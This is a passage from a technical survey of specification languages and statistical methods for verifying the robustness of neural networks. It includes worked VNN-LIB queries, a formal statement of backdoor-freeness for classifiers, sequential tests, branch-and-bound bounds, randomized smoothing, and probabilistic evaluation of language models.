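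As a result, the meaning of an assertion depends on the program that checks it. In the two-pixel example, 87.5% of uniformly random perturbations leave the label unchanged. The statistical engine with $\theta = 0.8$ should therefore accept the assertion above, while a program that searches for counterexamples should refute it. The assertion also doesn't specify the distribution of the perturbations, although the verdict can depend on it. Because $\theta$ applies to the assertion as a whole, a user cannot place it under a quantifier, as in "for every trigger, fewer than 80% of the images change to class 7".

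Some newer tools also answer universal questions with probabilistic evidence. NNV, which came fifth in the 2026 verification competition, includes a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that derives bounds from a sample. According to its developers' description, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, this method scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. However, the competition's queries have no field for a probability. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that neural networks would benefit from a probabilistic specification language.

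### VNN-LIB

VNN-LIB is the specification format of the competition. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, and the verifier reports whether one exists. The network itself is in a separate file in ONNX, a standard format for exchanging trained networks. In version 2.0, after a line that gives the version, the query for the example is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))

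(assert (>= X[0] 0.5))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.7))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.4))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.6))
(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

The four bounds describe the perturbation set, and the last line requires "speed limit" or "warning" to score at least as high as "stop sign". A verifier should answer "satisfiable" and return an input such as $(0.5, 0.6)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.04$, the bounds would be tighter and the answer would be "unsatisfiable", which would prove local robustness at that radius.

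The type `real` lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, while `float32` refers to the rounded arithmetic that a computer performs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) allows the less reliable real-number reasoning as long as the person writing the query explicitly agrees to it.

Version 1.0 had no such types and no mathematical definition of what a query means. It also had no formal grammar, so tools implemented incompatible variants. Each query could refer to only one network with one input, so researchers who wanted to compare two networks, or two runs of the same network, merged them into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then cannot transfer bounds between the two, and that it checks a different file from the one in use.

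Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard in December 2025. A query can now declare several networks. The keyword `equal-to` marks two declarations as the same network, so that the verifier can reuse its deductions, while `isomorphic-to` marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as one network before and after retraining. Queries can also constrain values inside a network.

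Verifiers do not yet fully support version 2.0 of the format. The competition grew from 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 11 teams and 30 benchmarks in 2026. All 24 benchmarks in the 2026 main track came in both versions of the format. Only four others, with 200 of the 3,618 problem instances, came only in version 2.0. Tools handled most of the version 2.0 files but went back to version 1.0 when they did not recognise a construct. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 next year.

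Even in version 2.0, a query tests only whether some assignment of input values satisfies all the assertions. The assertions contain no quantifiers, probabilities or references to dataset files. They also constrain individual numbers, so a perturbation set for a 784-pixel image takes 1,568 inequalities. Cordeiro and colleagues put one such robustness query in version 1.0 at a couple of thousand lines.

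### Vehicle and CAISAR

Vehicle and CAISAR are higher-level languages whose compilers generate the low-level queries. Cordeiro and colleagues print local robustness in both. Adapted to the two-pixel classifier, the Vehicle version is:

```
@network
classify : Tensor Rat [2] -> Tensor Rat [3]

bounded : Tensor Rat [2] -> Bool
bounded d = forall i . -0.1 <= d ! i <= 0.1

robust : Index 3 -> Tensor Rat [2] -> Bool
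robust label image = forall d .
  bounded d => (forall j . j != label =>
    classify (image + d) ! label > classify (image + d) ! j)
```

The symbol `!` selects an entry, so the last line compares two scores. The specification would be no longer for an image with thousands of pixels. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, use a similar notation, in which the central part of the property is:

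```
forall perturbed.
  has_length perturbed (length image) ->
  let perturbation = perturbed - image in
  bounded_by_epsilon perturbation eps ->
  advises label_bounds nn perturbed label
```

In both cases `label` comes from the dataset, so these specifications require the network to be correct as well as stable, while the SOCRATES formula only requires it to keep its original prediction.

The Vehicle and CAISAR specification languages can both read a dataset from a file. Vehicle's `foreach` produces a separate verdict for each image, while CAISAR's `CSV.forall_` requires a property to hold for every image in the file. Users can calculate the share of images that are locally robust by counting Vehicle's verdicts after the verifier has finished.

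Daggitt and colleagues explain that if a property uses only "for all", the Vehicle compiler negates it, so that the task becomes finding a counterexample. The compiler then splits the result at every "or" and sends each part to the verifier as a separate query. The example gives two queries, one for each wrong label. If a property mixes "for all" and "there exists" over network inputs, the compiler reports an error, because verifiers can handle only existential queries. CAISAR's grammar lets users nest both quantifiers freely, but a VNN-LIB query cannot directly express an alternation over infinitely many inputs.

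CAISAR translates specifications for nine verification tools, including competition winners. It can also build steps from the specification, such as feeding one network's output into another, into the graph of the network that the verifier receives. Vehicle's online documentation, *Verifying a specification*, lists only one query format, that of the verifier Marabou. In 2022, Vehicle users could write properties involving several networks, but Marabou could not yet read the resulting queries.

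In return, Vehicle connects the network to a proof about the system around it. Daggitt and colleagues specified a controller that steers a car on a straight road six units wide, with a crosswind and an imperfect sensor. The controller receives the current and previous sensor readings $x$ and $y$. The specification requires that whenever both lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

$$|f(x,y) + 2x - y| < 1.25$$

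Marabou proved this for a network of more than 20,000 nodes in about 20 seconds. Vehicle then exported the result to Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, where the researchers used it to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor error is at most 0.25. This requirement on the car reduces to an inequality about the network, unlike the braking formula of Seshia and colleagues, because the network's inputs are position readings instead of camera images.

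### Networks as part of the specification

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, tackle the problem that nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels. Their neuro-symbolic assertion language, NESAL, lets a specification use a second trained network as a predicate. Suppose $f$ steers a car and $g$ answers "yes" when it detects a stop sign. The requirement to brake at stop signs becomes

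$$\{x_1 = x_2\}\quad y_1 \leftarrow f(x_1) \wedge y_2 \leftarrow g(x_2)\quad \{y_2 = \text{yes} \rightarrow y_1 = \text{decelerate}\}$$

The first pair of braces contains the condition on the inputs, the middle part runs the networks, and the last pair contains the condition on the results. All variables are universal. The same network may appear more than once, so local robustness at an image $x^\star$ is

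$$\{d(x^\star, x) \le \varepsilon\}\quad y^\star \leftarrow f(x^\star) \wedge y \leftarrow f(x)\quad \{y^\star = y\}$$

The formula is correct if $y$ is a label. But in NESAL's general definition, $y$ is a vector of real outputs, so the formula would forbid any change in the scores. Elsewhere in the paper, Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the positions of the highest scores.

Xie and colleagues built a prototype of NESAL by extending Marabou, although Cordeiro and colleagues describe NESAL as having no implementation. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and on traffic signs reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, and checked whether each classifier outputs class $c$ whenever a specification network recognises that class. The prototype proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. It found a counterexample in every run on the digit networks except one, which reached the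 time limit.

These proofs are only as good as the specification network $g$. If $g$ never outputs "yes", every controller satisfies the requirement to brake. A counterexample may also be a meaningless pattern for which $g$ outputs "yes", because the property covers all possible inputs. Xie and colleagues therefore also use an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Large reproduction errors suggest that an input is unlike the training data, and the specification can exclude such inputs. A specification network could also replace the human label $h_\ell$ in Kawamoto's formulas, which depend on labels for images that nobody has seen.

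Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, also put networks into specifications, but they construct these networks by hand to compute exact conditions. One auxiliary network, $\mathrm{net}_{In}$, turns a box of numbers into the inputs that the property compares. Another, $\mathrm{net}_{Sat}$, takes those inputs and the resulting outputs and returns a number that is at least zero exactly when the condition is met. For local robustness in the two-pixel example, suitable choices are

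$$\mathrm{net}_{In}(d) = (0.6, 0.5) + d, \qquad \mathrm{net}_{Sat}(y) = \min(y_1 - y_2,\ y_1 - y_3)$$

with both entries of $d$ between −0.1 and 0.1. At $d = (-0.1, 0.1)$ the scores are 1.5, 1.8 and 1, so $\mathrm{net}_{Sat}$ returns −0.3 and the property is false. At exactly $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the leading scores can tie. This version accepts a tie, while the VNN-LIB and Vehicle versions above count it as a violation.

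The method is designed for properties of the whole input space. To express that an output never rises when input $i$ rises, $\mathrm{net}_{In}$ takes two arbitrary inputs and swaps their $i$-th entries if needed so that the second input has the larger one. The network under test then runs on both inputs, and $\mathrm{net}_{Sat}$ subtracts the second output from the first. Ordinary network layers can do all of this, since $\max(a,b) = \max(a-b, 0) + b$ and $\max(a-b,0)$ is the ReLU function applied to $a-b$. Joining the auxiliary networks to copies of the tested network gives one large network, and a standard verifier only has to prove that its single output is never negative.

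Boetius and Leue define two versions of global robustness that a useful classifier can meet. One limits how much the scores can change between any two close inputs. The other adds a "not robust here" label and requires any two close inputs to share a label unless at least one receives the added label.

*Towards a Unifying Logical Framework for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and Sun, 2022) uses matching logic, a general logic for defining programming languages and reasoning about programs, to describe the networks themselves. Axioms define how values propagate through feed-forward and recurrent networks with various activation functions. The framework includes temporal operators and covers ReLU temporal logic, an earlier logic for properties of networks with ReLU functions. Local robustness can keep its usual form, $\forall x'\,(\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \Rightarrow f(x') = f(x))$, with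 $f$ defined by axioms instead of an external file. Matching logic lets users nest first-order quantifiers freely, but the competition's verifiers do not read it. For this subject, it is mainly useful as a common foundation for defining other languages precisely.

### What each language can express

In the table, "several inputs" means that one formula can compare the network's outputs on different inputs.

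| Language | Inputs | Networks | Quantifiers over inputs | Dataset files | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOCRATES | several | one | "for all" only | no | only as an engine setting |
| VNN-LIB 1.0 | one | one | one search for a counterexample | no | no |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | several | several | one search for a counterexample | no | no |
| Vehicle | several | several | either kind, but not mixed | yes | no |
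| CAISAR | several | several | both kinds in the grammar | yes | no |
| NESAL | several | several, including trained predicates | "for all" only | no | no |
| Boetius and Leue's formalism | several | one, plus auxiliary networks | "for all" only | no | no |
| Matching logic | several | several | freely nested | no | no built-in operator |

None of these languages can express probabilistic robustness under a continuous distribution, such as "at least 99% of uniformly perturbed inputs keep their label". A user has to give the verifier the universal version, that all perturbed inputs keep their label, and leave the percentage to a separate statistical procedure. Frequencies over a dataset are easier to express, because the list of images is finite and the user can replace the probability with a count.

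### Stating a backdoor property

For $K$ images in $D_t$ and $m = \lceil \theta K \rceil$, a network violates backdoor-freeness if

$$\exists\tau\in\mathcal{T}:\ \#\{i \le K : f(x_i\oplus\tau) = t\} \ge m$$

Checking for a backdoor requires a single query that contains all the images and forces them to share a trigger. Separate queries could each find a different trigger, so counting their verdicts afterwards, which works for local robustness, does not work for backdoors.

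The requirement that one trigger work on every image can be written without alternating quantifiers, which most of these languages cannot handle. Because $D_t$ is a finite list, "for every image" can become an explicit "and" over $K$ copies of the network. This leaves only the search for a trigger, which verifiers can perform.

For example, take three stop-sign images for the two-pixel classifier. Their first pixels are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and their second pixel is always 0.5. A trigger may repaint the second pixel with any value up to 0.8, and the target label is "speed limit". The following VNN-LIB 2.0 query asks whether one trigger works on the first two images:

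```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))
(declare-network f-copy (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [3]))

(assert (== X[0] 0.6))
(assert (== V[0] 0.7))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.8))
(assert (and (> Y[1] Y[0]) (> Y[1] Y[2])))
(assert (and (> W[1] W[0]) (> W[1] W[2])))
```

The line `(== X[1] V[1])` makes the two copies share a trigger. The query is satisfiable, for instance with the value 0.75. Adding a third copy for the last image would make the query unsatisfiable, because that image requires a value above 0.9. The best success rate is therefore two thirds, so the classifier is backdoor-free for this trigger family at $\theta = 0.8$ but not at $\theta = 0.6$.

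Specifying a threshold below 100% requires a way to count images. One option is to list every set of $m$ images that would meet the threshold and join the alternatives with "or". This gives three alternatives for two images out of three, 45 for eight out of ten, and about $5\times10^{20}$ for 80 out of 100, which is far too many to write down.

Adding a switch variable for each image avoids this growth, and the query then grows only in proportion to the number of images. Each switch is either 0 or 1, and it can be 1 only if the target label has the highest score on its image. One more assertion requires the switches to add up to at least $m$. VNN-LIB allows variables only as parts of networks, so the user has to declare a dummy network that returns its input and use its inputs as the switches.

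Boetius and Leue's formalism offers another compact encoding. Pasting a patch at a fixed position is a linear operation, so $\mathrm{net}_{In}$ can take the nine pixel values of a 3-by-3 patch and return all $K$ stamped images. For each image, $\mathrm{net}_{Sat}$ subtracts the highest score among the other labels from the target label's score. It then sorts these differences using repeated minimum and maximum operations and returns the $m$-th largest with its sign reversed. The result is negative exactly when the target label scores highest on at least $m$ images. Sorting 128 numbers takes fewer than 1,500 comparisons. Each patch position needs a separate query, so a 28-by-28 image requires 676 queries.

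The other languages can express the property too, with varying convenience:

- SOCRATES and NESAL can use one variable per image, equations that make the patches identical, and a postcondition that rules out $m$ successes. The user has to write out all the images.
- Vehicle and CAISAR can load the images from a file. In Vehicle, a fold, which is a function that runs through a list, can add up the successes. However, the 2022 compiler turns each "if" into separate cases, so $K$ images could produce as many as $2^K$ of them.
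- VNN-LIB 1.0 can express the property only if the user first merges the stamping step and the $K$ copies into one network.
- Matching logic can state it as an ordinary formula, but the user would need another way to check it.

All of these encodings cover only the listed images. None of the languages can express the success rate over the population those images come from, because that rate is a probability. Pham and Sun handle it with their hypothesis test instead.

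Queries grow with the number of images, so it is more practical to check small batches, as Pham and Sun do. Their example digit recogniser has 30 hidden neurons, so a query about 100 images has 3,000 hidden neurons. With switches, the query also contains 100 either-or conditions, and Cordeiro and colleagues warn that each one drastically increases the computation needed for verification.

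## Checking a probability bound on robustness

Most procedures for checking probabilistic robustness draw random perturbations and have a small chance of giving a wrong verdict. A few divide the perturbation set into regions and prove bounds that hold with certainty, but only for networks with very few inputs. The unknown quantity is the failure rate $q = \mu(F_x)$, the probability that a perturbation from the chosen distribution changes the label.

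### Samples of a fixed size

Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent perturbations and none of them changes the label. If the failure rate were $q$, this would happen with probability $(1-q)^n$. To conclude with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs $0.999^n \le 0.01$, which gives

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.999} \ \approx\ 4602.9$$

or 4,603 draws. The required number is roughly $4.6/q$, so a bound ten times lower needs ten times as many draws. It does not depend on the number of pixels or neurons, although a larger network takes longer to run on each draw. The tester also doesn't need to know the weights. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, exploited this with a tool called PROVERO, which only has to run the network. It produced robustness certificates for large networks on which the verifiers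 of the time reached no verdict.

If $k$ of the $n$ draws fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple upper bound on the failure rate, with confidence $1-\alpha$:

$$q \ \le\ \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

This bound is very loose for rare failures. After 4,603 draws without a failure it gives 2.24% instead of 0.1%, and reaching 0.1% would take about 2.3 million draws. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact binomial distribution instead. It is the value $u$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have probability exactly $\alpha$:

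$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = \alpha$$

Setting $k=0$ gives the earlier figure of 4,603 draws. One failure in 4,603 draws raises the bound to 0.144%. To allow one failure and still conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester has to plan for 6,636 draws.

The tester also has to fix $n$ in advance. Someone who plans 4,603 draws, sees one failure and then extends the sample to 6,636 gives the network a second chance to pass. If the network's true failure rate is 0.1%, this raises the chance of wrongly accepting it from 1% to 1.6%.

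When a tester checks many images, or several target labels in a backdoor test, the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities (the union bound). For an overall error probability of at most 1%, each of 100 tests may have an error probability of 0.01%. That takes 9,206 draws per image, only twice as many as before. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the same correction to language models that screen inputs for attacks. It computes a Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of attacks that each candidate prompt misses, with a union bound over all the candidates. The guarantee therefore holds for whichever passing prompt is chosen.

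### Wald's sequential test

A fixed sample wastes effort when the first few hundred draws already settle the question. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test decides after every draw whether to continue. Let $p = 1-q$ be the probability that a perturbed input keeps its label, and let $\theta$ be the required value. The user chooses a margin $\delta$, and the test compares two hypotheses:

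$$H_0:\ p \ge p_0 = \theta+\delta \qquad\qquad H_1:\ p \le p_1 = \theta-\delta$$

The values between $p_1$ and $p_0$ form the indifference region, where the user accepts either verdict. The user also sets two error rates: $\alpha$, the tolerated chance of rejecting $H_0$ when it is true, and $\beta$, the tolerated chance of accepting $H_0$ when $H_1$ is true.

The test tracks a ratio $R$, the likelihood of the results under $p_1$ divided by their likelihood under $p_0$. $R$ starts at 1. Each draw that keeps its label multiplies $R$ by $p_1/p_0$, and each draw that doesn't multiplies it by $(1-p_1)/(1-p_0)$. The test accepts $H_0$ as soon as $R \le \beta/(1-\alpha)$ and $H_1$ as soon as $R \ge (1-\beta)/\alpha$.

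In an example, Pham and colleagues set $\theta = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.005$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$. Each success then multiplies $R$ by 0.9895, each failure multiplies it by 1.222, and the limits are 0.0526 and 19. The test accepts $H_0$ after 280 successes in a row and $H_1$ after 15 failures in a row. If $p$ is close to 0.95, the effects of successes and failures on $R$ nearly cancel out, and the test takes about 4,100 draws on average. Halving $\delta$ roughly quadruples that number.

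Strictly, an accepted $H_0$ supports only the claim that $p$ exceeds 0.945, although Pham and colleagues interpret it as showing that $p$ is at least $\theta$. The 5% limit on wrong acceptances applies only when $p$ is 0.945 or less, and at $p = 0.95$ the test accepts $H_0$ about half the time. A user who needs 95% should therefore set $p_1$, not $\theta$, to 0.95.

### The two engines of SOCRATES

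SOCRATES has a statistical model checking engine that uses Wald's test. The engine draws random inputs, discards those that do not meet the precondition, and checks the postcondition on the rest. Pham and colleagues demonstrate it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that give steering advice to unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs, and "property 2" forbids one of the five labels in a region of the input space. With the settings above, the test accepted $H_0$ for one network after 300 samples, in less than a second. The test stops at exactly 300 samples if one fails and 299 succeed, so one of the samples seems to have violated the property. Accepting $H_0$ was still correct procedure, because one failure in 300 is compatible with a 95% requirement.

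The other engine, a falsifier, searches for a violation by optimisation. It turns "the precondition is true and the postcondition is false" into a loss, a number that is zero when an input meets this condition and positive otherwise. A requirement $a \ge b$ contributes $\max(0, b-a)$. The engine adds the losses of conditions joined by "and" and multiplies those joined by "or". The L-BFGS-B algorithm then uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the input and reduce the loss, keeping every entry within its permitted range. For the stop-sign classifier at $(0.6, 0.5)$, the condition that "speed limit" scores at least as high as "stop sign" has the loss $\max(0, 3x_1-3x_2)$. This loss starts at 0.3 and reaches zero at $(0.55, 0.55)$.

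In the published definition, the loss for "these two labels differ" is constant while the labels are the same, so a gradient method has no direction to follow. Writing the formula as a comparison of scores, as in the example, avoids this.

Pham and colleagues ran both engines on 2,494 tasks, involving 73 networks and a mix of safety, local robustness and fairness properties.

| Engine | Outcome | Total time |
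|---|---|---|
| Falsifier | 1,002 counterexamples | 1 h 49 min |
| Wald's test, $\theta = 0.90$ | 2,368 accepted, 126 rejected | 41 min |
| Wald's test, $\theta = 0.95$ | 2,341 accepted, 153 rejected | 42 min |
| Wald's test, $\theta = 0.99$ | 2,280 accepted, 214 rejected | 44 min |

The time hardly depends on $\theta$ because the margin stays the same. Without any failures, the test accepts after 265, 280 or 292 draws.

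In at least 788 tasks, the falsifier found a counterexample even though the test accepted the 99% requirement. For one small MNIST network, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, the falsifier found counterexamples for 89 of 99 images, and the test accepted all 99. These results are consistent because a counterexample shows only that the property doesn't hold for every input, which the 99% requirement allows.

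The falsifier can also miss violations that random sampling finds. In 86 tasks that checked the fairness of an income classifier, it found counterexamples in 24, but the test rejected 41 at $\theta = 0.99$. The test rejects only after drawing failures, and each failure is a counterexample, so the falsifier must have missed counterexamples in at least 17 tasks. A search that finds no counterexample is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

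### Failures too rare to sample

A tester would need 4.6 billion draws without a failure to confirm with 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a billion. Estimating a rate that small with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 100 billion draws. Webb and colleagues avoid needing so many draws by using multilevel splitting, a technique that physicists developed in the 1950s. It expresses a very small probability as a product of moderate ones that are each easy to estimate.

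The method relies on the score gap $s(x')$, which is zero or more when the label changes and tells how close an unchanged label is to changing. For a rising sequence of levels $L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K$ with $L_0 = -\infty$ and $L_K = 0$,

$$\Pr[s(x') \ge 0] = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr[s(x') \ge L_k \mid s(x') \ge L_{k-1}]$$

The earlier two-pixel classifier, with labels A and B, changes its label when $d_1+d_2 > 0.18$. Under uniform noise, a tenth of all perturbations have $d_1+d_2$ above 0.111, and a twentieth of those exceed 0.18. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.05 gives the failure rate of 0.5%. For a rate of one in a billion, nine levels with a probability of one tenth each would be enough.

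The algorithm chooses the levels as it goes along:

1. Draw $N$ perturbations from the distribution and compute $s$ for each.
2. Set the next level so that about a tenth of them lie above it, or to zero if at least a tenth already change the label.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ again.
4. Give every copy many small random moves, rejecting any move that falls below the level or, for uniform noise, leaves the perturbation set. This spreads the copies over the region above the level.
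5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the fractions.

If the running product falls below a chosen minimum, the algorithm stops and returns zero. Without this rule it would never finish on a network that has no failures.

Webb and colleagues used 10,000 samples with 1,000 moves each, or 10 million network runs per level, so estimating a rate of one in a billion would take about 90 million runs. They tested splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. It correctly classified all 500 properties, 172 with violations and 328 without, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes and $10^{10}$ draws per property, and missed the violations in the eight properties where they were rarest. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, compared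 with about an hour for plain sampling.

The method can also reveal side effects of training. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network's failure rate as they trained it to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The rate under random changes of up to 0.2 also fell, but the rate under changes of up to 0.3 began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data.

A positive estimate comes with actual counterexamples, so it proves that the network is not locally robust. The size of the estimate has weaker support than a Clopper–Pearson bound, because the estimate is unbiased only if the moves in step 4 produce perfectly representative samples, and in practice the copies remain correlated. If the failures lie in an isolated region and $s$ rises towards another part of the perturbation set, the samples may gather in that part and miss the failures. Splitting also has the limits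 of any random measure, and Webb and colleagues note that an attacker may find counterexamples in a set too small for the algorithm to detect.

### Bounds that hold with certainty

If a network has finitely many possible inputs, counting the failures gives the exact failure rate under a uniform distribution. An image with 20 black-or-white pixels has 1,048,576 versions, so if 5,243 of them change the label, the failure rate is 0.5%. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) presents NPAQ, a tool that does this for binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. Such a network can be written as a formula with true-or-false variables, and NPAQ counts the assignments for which a given property holds. According to *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020), the tool can measure robustness, fairness and the effectiveness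 of backdoor attacks.

NPAQ estimates the number of solutions rather than listing them one by one. Its algorithm is probably approximately correct, meaning the estimate lies within a stated factor of the true count with a stated probability. This guarantee allows for error, but its accuracy is relative to the count, so it does not get worse when failures are rare.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents an algorithm that removes the chance of error. It starts with one box containing all permitted inputs and uses abstract interpretation to bound the network's outputs on that box. If the output bounds show that every input in the box has the property, the algorithm adds the box's probability to a lower bound $\ell$. If they show that every input violates the property, it subtracts the box's probability from an upper bound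 $u$, which starts at 1. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats the process on the parts, starting with the most probable ones. The true probability always lies between $\ell$ and $u$, so the user can stop at any time.

In the two-pixel example with labels A and B, the first box is the square of all changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel. The table shows the results of cutting every undecided square into quarters.

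| Round | Proved to keep the label | Proved to change it | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 93.75% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 3 | 98.44% | 0% | 1.56% |
| 4 | 98.83% | 0% | 1.17% |
| 5 | 99.02% | 0.29% | 0.68% |

The fifth round proves the 99% property and refutes the 99.9% property, without determining that the exact value is 99.5%.

Boetius and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound and, with suitable rules for choosing and splitting boxes, complete under mild conditions. The main condition is that the probability does not exactly equal the required threshold. If it did, the bounds would approach the threshold forever without showing whether the probability meets it. The implementation does not account for rounding errors. The algorithm needs a formula for the probability of each box. Many distributions have one, and for correlated Gaussian noise, users can add a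 linear layer that turns independent noise into correlated noise.

The algorithm took 21 seconds on average, on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, to bound how often an ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50 neurons assigns a given label to randomly perturbed inputs. An earlier tool, SpaceScanner, took 33 minutes on better hardware. Boetius and colleagues also bounded how often three ACAS Xu networks violate property 2 on uniformly random inputs. Another tool, ProVe_SLR, computed the exact rates.

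| Result | Network $N_{4,3}$ | Network $N_{4,9}$ | Network $N_{5,8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after 10 s | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Bounds after 1 min | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Bounds after 1 h | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact rate | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

The bounds prove within an hour that $N_{4,9}$ satisfies the property on at least 99% of inputs and that the other two networks do not. Wald's test, as Pham and colleagues configured it, takes about a second, but at $\theta = 0.99$ its indifference region covers violation rates from 0.5% to 1.5%. The rate for $N_{4,3}$ is in that region, so the test could return either result for it.

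The number of inputs limits this method much more than the number of neurons does. On census data with four input variables, increasing the network size to as many as 10,000 neurons made little difference to the running time. With ten neurons and seven variables, the algorithm finished in less than 30 minutes, but with eight variables it exceeded the one-hour limit. For a 28-by-28 image, halving the range of each pixel once would divide the perturbation set into about $10^{236}$ boxes. Boetius and colleagues note that the general problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

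Later work tries to choose the regions better. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then builds regression trees that divide the space along it. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on the values that enter the network's neurons instead of on the inputs. The best ordinary verifiers also split on neurons, but Boetius and colleagues caution that the resulting regions are not boxes, which makes their probabilities slow to compute.

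### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses a probability under noise to prove a universal property, but for a different classifier. Starting from a classifier $f$, it defines a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns the label $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}[f(x+\eta) = c]$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for $g$. If $f$ gives the most common label with probability at least $p > 1/2$ under the noise at $x$, then $g$ keeps that label for every input whose Euclidean distance from $x$ is less than

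$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326 \approx 1.16$.

To see why, suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance $r$. The noise is then centered on the new input, so the probability that $f$ returns the label may fall. It falls most if $f$ returns the label only on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves the input straight toward that boundary. In this worst case, the boundary lies at a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, and the probability after the move is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. As long as $r < R$, this exceeds one half, so the label is still the most probable.

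Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so a certification program estimates it by sampling. A small first sample selects the candidate label, and a separate sample gives a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its probability. In the example, 459 noisy copies that all get the label are enough to establish the radius of 1.16 with 99% confidence. The number of copies needed grows quickly with the radius. With an error probability of 0.1%, 100,000 copies that all agree give a radius of $3.81\sigma$, and a billion would increase the radius by only about half.

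The guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius, including any that an attacker chooses, but it applies to $g$, not $f$. If $f$ mislabels only a tiny region around a clean photograph, $g$ can still label the photograph correctly and be provably robust there, while $f$ alone gives the wrong label. Each prediction by $g$ requires running $f$ on many noisy copies of the input. The classifier $f$ also has to work well on noisy images, which becomes harder as $\sigma$ grows.

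Cohen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that was correct and certifiably robust within a radius of 0.5 on 49% of images. They reported that no other certified defence had proved feasible on ImageNet. A radius of 0.5 allows a substantial change to a few pixels, but an attacker who changes all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image equally can change each by less than a third of one level on the 256-level brightness scale.

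*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other noise distributions, which give regions of different shapes, and a series of negative results about the method. A certificate does not show that the label is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the certified radius to measure the strength of attacks on smoothed classifiers. An attack is stronger if $g$ provably keeps the wrong label in a larger region around the adversarial input.

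### Language models

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or parts of words) and usually picks one at random, so a single prompt can lead to many responses. A specification can therefore require an acceptable response with a stated probability over a distribution of prompts, the model's outputs, or both.

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for prompt distributions. A Lumos program draws parts of a scenario at random from a graph, turns them into a prompt, sends it to the model and checks the response. The program repeats this with independent prompts and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an acceptable answer. In one application, it generates driving scenes in a simulator and asks models that process images about them. With 200 scenes per test and 95% confidence, the probability of a correct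 answer was in these ranges:

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 0.89–0.96 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 0.78–0.88 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 0.19–0.30 | 0.58–0.71 |
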